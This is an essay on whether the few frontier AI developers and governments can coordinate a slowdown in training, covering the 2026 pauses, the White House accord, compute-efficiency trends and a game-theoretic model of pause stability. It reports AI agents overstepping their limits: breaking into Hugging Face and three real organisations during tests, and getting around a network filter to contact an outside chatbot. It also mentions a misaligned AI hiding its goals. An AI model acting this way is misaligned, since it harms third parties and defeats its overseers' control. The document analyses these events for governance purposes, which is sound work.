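Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, only two governments need to agree at first, fewer than the number of companies. But they are each other's main rivals, and each would lose a great deal of money and power if the other cheated.

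The companies have far more to lose than the biologists of 1974, none of whom had a commercial product. The largest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Much of this investment would keep its value during a pause in training, because companies could keep running existing models for customers. But investors have paid for growth, and OpenAI's spending plans make sense only if its future models earn far more than its current ones.

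### Small for a different reason

| | Fission, early 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | Two were trying to detect the neutrons from fission; others could have joined | No reliable count; few before EcoRI, many more after it | Five developers with the most computing power; about a dozen with close followers |
| Cost of entry | A strong neutron source and the skill to use it | Reagents from a supplier and an ordinary laboratory | Billions of dollars for computing, and experienced staff |
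| Money at stake | Little; the US Army and Navy had provided $6,000 by February 1940 | Mostly research grants, with one patent application during the moratorium | About $50 billion in computing for OpenAI alone in 2026 |
| Rivalry between states | Severe, with war approaching and Germany outside the plan | The Cold War, but no open race in this research | Open competition between the United States and China |
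| Visibility of the work | Low until somebody published | Low until somebody published | High for large sites, low for what their chips are doing |

Frontier training has few capable groups, closer in number to fission than to machine learning as a whole. In that sense it is a small field, which supports the idea that an expensive subfield can have few members even when its parent field is huge.

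But frontier training is a small field because it is expensive, whereas fission was a small field because few physicists had yet taken an interest in chain reactions. Luis Alvarez could observe fission the day after he read about it, using equipment already in his laboratory. A company starting on a frontier model today would need tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them, and other people would probably notice. The number of frontier developers should therefore grow more slowly than a field that anyone can join, and negotiators would have more warning of new entrants.

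The same expense makes each member less willing to stop. Berg could pause his own experiment and continue with other work. The head of an AI company who wanted to stop would have to persuade investors, and perhaps a government that regards the company as a national asset. Berg believed scientists had to act before commercial interests dominated research. By that standard, it was already too late when frontier training became a separate field, because companies have dominated it from the start.

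In the compliance formula, having fewer groups raises the chance that all of them comply, but a higher risk of defection by each group lowers it. If each group had a 1% chance of breaking an agreement, the chance that all would comply would be 95% with five groups and 89% with 12. If each had a 10% chance, which may be more realistic for competitors with billions of dollars at stake, those figures would fall to 59% and 28%. A higher risk from each group can therefore cancel the benefit of a small number, as it did when two groups failed to agree in 1939.

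Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept limits on their research, but it is weak evidence for frontier training. The biologists' pause was short and narrow, and one public funder could later enforce the rules. No single funder has that power over the leading AI developers. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies much less on goodwill, because governments would track the chips and inspect the large sites. Such monitoring would be much harder in a field where researchers needed only an ordinary laboratory.

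## What the few frontier developers have done about restraint, 2023–2026

The few companies able to train frontier models have had several chances to show restraint together. The first came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months, but no leading developer paused, and other companies soon trained models on GPT-4's scale.

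For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he disagreed with almost every line. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that the letter was more a public warning than an attempt to negotiate. The pause would also have burdened OpenAI most, since competitors could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4.

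In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a different reason for rejecting the letter. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view. When only OpenAI had trained a model on GPT-4's scale, the companies had fewer rivals to persuade but, if Amodei is right, less use for the time a pause would have given them.

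In October 2025 the institute published a second letter, signed by five Nobel laureates, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

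The old pledge depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, but the new policy also depends on how close the company's rivals are. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. By June the company had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

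Anthropic sometimes held back a finished product. Amodei said in October that it had withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. But a company that delays a release can keep using the model internally, including for research on the next one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if AI systems began improving their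 successors faster than people could understand or control them, but they did not ask for a pause.

Many of the signatories were senior enough to influence their companies' decisions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

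The comments signatories published alongside it show how little they had agreed on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Business Standard reports that others worried about rules that would favour a few large companies over smaller ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who was much more alarmed, called the race deadly and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

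Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. The signatories' comments also fit a less hopeless situation, in which each company wants to slow down only if the others do.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a company values the outcome at 3 if everyone slows down, at 1 if it races and at least one rival does too, and at 0 if it slows down while a rival races. If racing while everyone else slows down is worth 4, the company will always race unless it is penalized. If racing alone is worth only 2, the company should slow down whenever it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all its rivals will. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to be 84% confident in each, and with 11 rivals, 94%. Having few companies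 therefore helps most when they want to slow down and lack only confidence that the others will.

### What stopped between July and September 2026

Some restraint that summer came from the government. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. These orders restricted only the use of finished models, so the companies could continue training new ones.

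The companies' pauses mostly followed accidents. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error) for two weeks. The pause covered training aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

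Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

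These pauses overlapped enough that the industry seemed to have slowed down. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared August to the part of a motor race when drivers must follow a safety car, but added that the companies had no formal agreement. Each company was dealing mainly with its own failures and decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI released a successor within about two months of shelving one model, and by late November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #196*.

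### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed something more deliberate. He had two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one at Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
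2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. This could partly make up for what satellite photographs can't show, since an evaluator inside a company can see what its chips are doing.

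Amodei divided the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He compared this last agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

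Amodei's figures show why the second step is not enough. He hopes slowing down would give safety work "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But he says American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, which he later put at rarely more than six to 12 months. So unless their lead grew, American companies acting alone could seldom gain the time he wants. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which might widen the lead but also give the Chinese government less reason to cooperate. The state-run *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

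### Quick endorsements and a legal obstacle

Rival executives responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published the essay. Altman agreed an hour and a half later that the companies needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

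Of those who agreed, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, but neither Musk nor Hassabis made a comparable commitment that day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would restrict only the release of those capabilities, whereas Amodei was mainly worried about what companies might develop and use internally.

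Antitrust law might prevent companies from slowing down together even if they wanted to. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both may be right, because sharing safety research is much less likely to break the law than agreeing on a maximum rate of progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

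Having only a few developers can make the antitrust problem worse. If the five richest developers agree to slow down, they can look like a cartel, whereas a safety rule agreed on by hundreds of laboratories looks like a professional standard. State legislators cannot exempt anyone from federal antitrust law, but in September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

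### Opponents of the plan

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without his support, the companies had little prospect of an antitrust exemption or a treaty. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Companies did stop work without a joint agreement, which gives his view some support. But a company that decides alone when to stop can only guard against dangers it recognises, and OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack after it had happened.

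Other critics suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

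A commercial motive would not make the argument wrong, but it would make a promise less reliable, because a company that benefits from appearing cautious may prefer restraint that requires little sacrifice. Sacks's challenge is a fair way to distinguish this from more substantial restraint, provided outsiders can see whether a company has slowed down and what it gave up.

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of building leading models so that its safety practices will influence competitors. He thinks this encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices remain "woefully inadequate". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

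### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first five companies are the developers with the most computing power, and Nvidia is the main designer of their chips, so the six represented more of their field's capacity than six companies could in most fields.

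Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would test the same controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, and it does not limit the size or speed of training.

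Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date too. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company could meet all of them without delaying a model.

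The governments of the two leading countries also began to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the talks simply an AI dialogue. The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks might lead to limits on training, though the announcement included none.

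### A delay and a counterproposal, October to December 2026

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Incidents had prompted most of the summer's pauses, but Amodei said that none had prompted this delay.

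Besides accepting a delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

The company also announced an experimental waiting period of 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. He wanted a law requiring every frontier company to wait about 60 to 90 days for each significantly more powerful model. He also proposed compulsory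 risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. To control the pace of development, he suggested that a law could either limit the computing power spent on improving capabilities or forbid companies from training and deploying models beyond a certain level without adequate safeguards. He preferred the second option.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when pretraining starts. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The blog's stronger point is that the delay had not kept Anthropic from releasing new models or raising money, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and raised $81.3 billion ten days later. The delay would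 hurt the company later, if a competitor gained customers because Anthropic's next model arrived late. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They wanted flexible limits on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence, with companies moving to a higher tier only after showing that they could manage its risks. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also did not announce a matching delay.

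The companies have made more progress on giving outsiders access. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* discussed OpenAI's announcement that it would allow them in at least some form.

Legislators have started to draft binding rules. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled proposals in November that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her proposed FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal standards and treat self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

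### How much of the restraint was joint

| Measure | Companies | What they held back | Joint | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to finished models | No | Yes |
| August pauses | OpenAI, Anthropic | Some training and tests, for two weeks or more | No | No |
| September halt | OpenAI | Training and other work with tools, and one release | No | No |
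| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nothing | Partly, since OpenAI matched Anthropic | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Pretraining delay | Anthropic | A new model, for at least six weeks | No | No |

Whenever a company voluntarily held back work, it acted alone. When companies acted together, they agreed to let people inspect their work but not to do less of it. The only legally binding restraint came from the government and concerned access to finished models.

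The small number of developers does seem to have made communication easier. Four rival executives took a public position within nine hours, and six companies signed the same document within three weeks. In 1939 Szilárd needed two months of letters and cables to get a refusal from Paris. But political pressure may explain some of the speed, since the mid-term elections were approaching and members of Congress were demanding action.

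There is less evidence that having few competitors made the companies willing to give anything up. Most of their pauses followed their own accidents, and a company might have stopped for the same reason with 50 competitors. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in February suggests that even a few close rivals can discourage restraint. Its later delay shows that a company may still stop for a few weeks without a promise from the others, which would not happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma. But that delay lasted six weeks and involved one company, whereas in 1974 the biologists all stopped at once, for seven months.

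OpenAI's decision to match the embedded evaluators is the best sign that one company's restraint can spread to another, but it required little sacrifice. A better test would be for two of the companies to postpone comparable training runs at the same time and let evaluators confirm it. That might require an antitrust exemption, which they do not have. Even if the five largest American developers all postponed runs this way, China's leading companies would remain outside the arrangement, as they are outside the accord.

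## How long restraint on frontier training would stay possible

AI companies accepted audits and embedded evaluators in 2026, and governments could one day use these to enforce a limit on training. That would work only while training a dangerous model takes resources that few organisations have and that outsiders can see. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) lists 15 developments that could end those conditions or make governments unwilling to act. He calls them pathways to losing the option of restraint.

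Barnett has a motive to conclude that time is short, because he works for MIRI, which favours a halt, and co-wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. But as he points out, governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need largely the same controls.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Under the restraint Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters into monitored sites, track new chips, and restrict research that would weaken the ban. People could still use existing models. The aim would be to prevent "catastrophically dangerous" models, which he defines as those that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could do either after someone modified them.

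| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Steadily better methods; new approaches, including more computing at the time of use | Training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
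| Dangerous models | Development of one; its release; release of one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

He rates five pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. These ratings are his own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities or costs to them. Two of the five that are almost impossible to reverse, better methods and the use of more computing power when running models, are already under way. The other three involve a catastrophically dangerous model, which his plan assumes nobody has built yet.

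His analysis centres on the development of such a model because eight of the other 14 pathways could lead directly to it. Training the model takes a huge cluster but running it does not, so after training, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well. Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because developers routinely make many copies during training and no country could prove to a rival that it had destroyed them all. An agreement of this kind therefore has to come while the danger is still a prediction, which is when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, it is hardest to justify.

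Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. "We may only know once we have passed a threshold," he writes, and he recommends acting early for that reason. That also makes his warning hard to test. He gives good reasons to think restraint is getting more difficult, but no way to tell whether governments have two years left or 20.

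### How fast training gets cheaper

Better methods are the easiest of these pathways to measure. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how they combine with better chips. If a developer spends i dollars on computing, the performance p of its model is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts money into arithmetic operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5.

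Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The access effect is that more groups can reach that level. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can stay ahead and will probably be the first to encounter a new danger.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about 4.2 years without buying more chips. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the leader's training runs after 4.2 years would be about 850 times as large as today's.

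An agreement that froze the size of training runs would stop most of the leader's progress in this example but none of the small company's. Pilz and colleagues note that smaller developers catch up wherever extra performance stops being useful, and a legal ceiling would have much the same effect. This is why Barnett and Scher want to limit research as well as chips. Without limits on research, the agreement would have to cover more groups every year.

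Estimates of the rate vary widely. Barnett cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. Its central estimate is ninefold for models that used the most efficient methods of their time.

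The way researchers calculate the rate explains part of the spread. In *A Rosetta Stone*, a model's score rises by 0.168 units each time its training computing grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and by 0.297 units a year with computing held constant. The computing needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Because the ratio is an exponent, small errors in it change the factor a lot. If computing contributed a quarter less to the score than estimated, the factor calculated from the same data would be nearly 11.

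If the training time and the type of chip stay the same, the number of chips needed to train a model that takes 100,000 today falls as follows.

| Chips needed | Years at threefold a year | Years at sixfold a year | Years at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

On these figures, a model that today needs one of the world's largest sites to train would need only 1,000 chips within one to four years. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether inspectors could find so few chips. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers. Better chips would shorten all these times.

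However, the table is unreliable as a forecast because it extends a rate measured over a few years across a 6,250-fold reduction, and the rate probably depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save much less computing in small runs than in large ones, and nobody has measured how much they would save on 16 modern chips.

Past progress also happened while researchers had more computing power every year and could publish their findings. A serious agreement would change both conditions and probably slow progress. But a new approach to training could suddenly cut the computing power required, and AI systems that do research could speed up progress. The estimates also concern scores on general tests, and nobody knows which score would correspond to a dangerous model. The direction of change is much better established than any date in the table.

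### When programs do the research

Limits on research are easier to check when few people can do it. Scher suggests interviews, protected whistleblowers and resident auditors, all of which depend on knowing who the researchers are. A secret programme would also have to recruit some of them, and colleagues might notice when they left.

If AI systems could do the research themselves, the number of human researchers in a group would be a poor measure of its capability. Suppose, for illustration, that one automated researcher needs eight chips. An organisation with 10,000 chips and a handful of staff could then run 1,250 of them day and night. Inspectors would have to count chips and find out who had a copy of the model. Barnett therefore classifies models that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous, even if they could do no other serious harm.

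Automation might not help newcomers as much as this suggests, because researchers have to test their ideas and some tests need large clusters. According to Scher, nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing power limits frontier research. If computing power is the main constraint, an organisation with a thousand automated researchers and few spare chips would produce mostly untested ideas. Scher also sees one advantage for inspectors, which is that closely monitoring a program raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

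Evidence from the second half of 2026 shows that research inside the leading companies is extensively but not fully automated. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages are based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

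An independent test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test was very small and the models have improved since, but it suggests that research engineering has become easier to automate than judging what a result means.

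A group without experienced researchers is still at a serious disadvantage, but that may soon change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. An agreement that relied on monitoring human researchers might be out of date by the time governments had negotiated it.

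### Waiting until the harm is visible

All this favours an early agreement, but governments may not be willing to make one until something goes badly wrong. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the chance to shape AI is rapidly disappearing, but also that meaningful international cooperation might become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act.

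The events of 2026 partly support them. Companies that had ignored the call for a pause in 2023, when the harm was hypothetical, stopped some of their work after their own accidents. These stoppages did not amount to a joint limit on training, so either the incidents were not serious enough or visible harm is not sufficient to produce one.

The most detailed plan for a late agreement is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and his colleagues there describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July and summarised its main proposal as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

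The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the agreement comes about. Several alarming episodes convince the American government that it is losing control, but it fears that China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down. China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so it finds an enforced tie appealing. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. AI then continues to improve under a shared limit, with a long pause at about the level of the best human experts.

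The plan's designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. This estimate matters because a secret project could also benefit from better methods. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

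They give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He also says visible harm may come too late to be a useful warning, because a capable AI system with the wrong goals might hide them until nobody could stop it.

If governments wait for a crisis, they would also have to wait for the equipment to monitor data centres, which Astral Codex Ten reports would take one or two years to get ready. If better methods reduce computing needs sixfold a year, our example model would need only about 2,800 chips after two years, down from 100,000. Governments that expect to want an agreement later can avoid some of the delay by building the equipment now.

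Barnett recommends this kind of preparation. He wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require new chips to report their location, and make companies disclose what their models can do. None of these steps would stop anyone from training a model today, so they are easier to defend than a halt if the danger turns out to be small. They would keep restraint possible, though they would somewhat reduce privacy and hinder countries that want their own chip industry.

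### The time limit on a pause

Even an agreement reached in time might not last. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November, models a pause between two countries and asks when one of them would be better off cheating. Capability runs from 0, for a model that can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader is at F and the follower at F_B. The follower advances at the rate

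dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0).

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a. The follower's research capacity grows at rate γ, and φ represents how much further research speeds up as models become more capable. The second part is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and its progress slows. With a constant speed of own research and an initial gap G, it catches up after

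T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Gan's main example assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and used it to calculate that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. On that assumption, a leader could pause alone for about twice as long as its apparent lead. American companies could then slow down for longer than Amodei suggested when he said they should not slow down by more than their lead over China. But Scher and colleagues thought that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

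Suppose both countries pause capabilities work. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. If the follower secretly resumes work late in the pause, it has far more computing power than at the start, so it reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart once it discovers the breach. This window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country has broken the agreement.

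A shorter window requires better monitoring. Gan gives each country these values for the possible outcomes:

- 3.2 if it cheats and its rival fails to respond in time
- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival races

Inspectors discover a breach at an average rate of m discoveries a month, so with a window of w months they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Both countries then race. Cheating does not pay as long as

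m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w ≈ 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a joint pause over a race. The necessary monitoring reaches that cost when the window is 6.89 months long.

| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
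| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. That date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
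| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. Countries with equal computing power have the most trouble because, from the start, a rival only six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. Cheaper monitoring could make an agreement between them possible.

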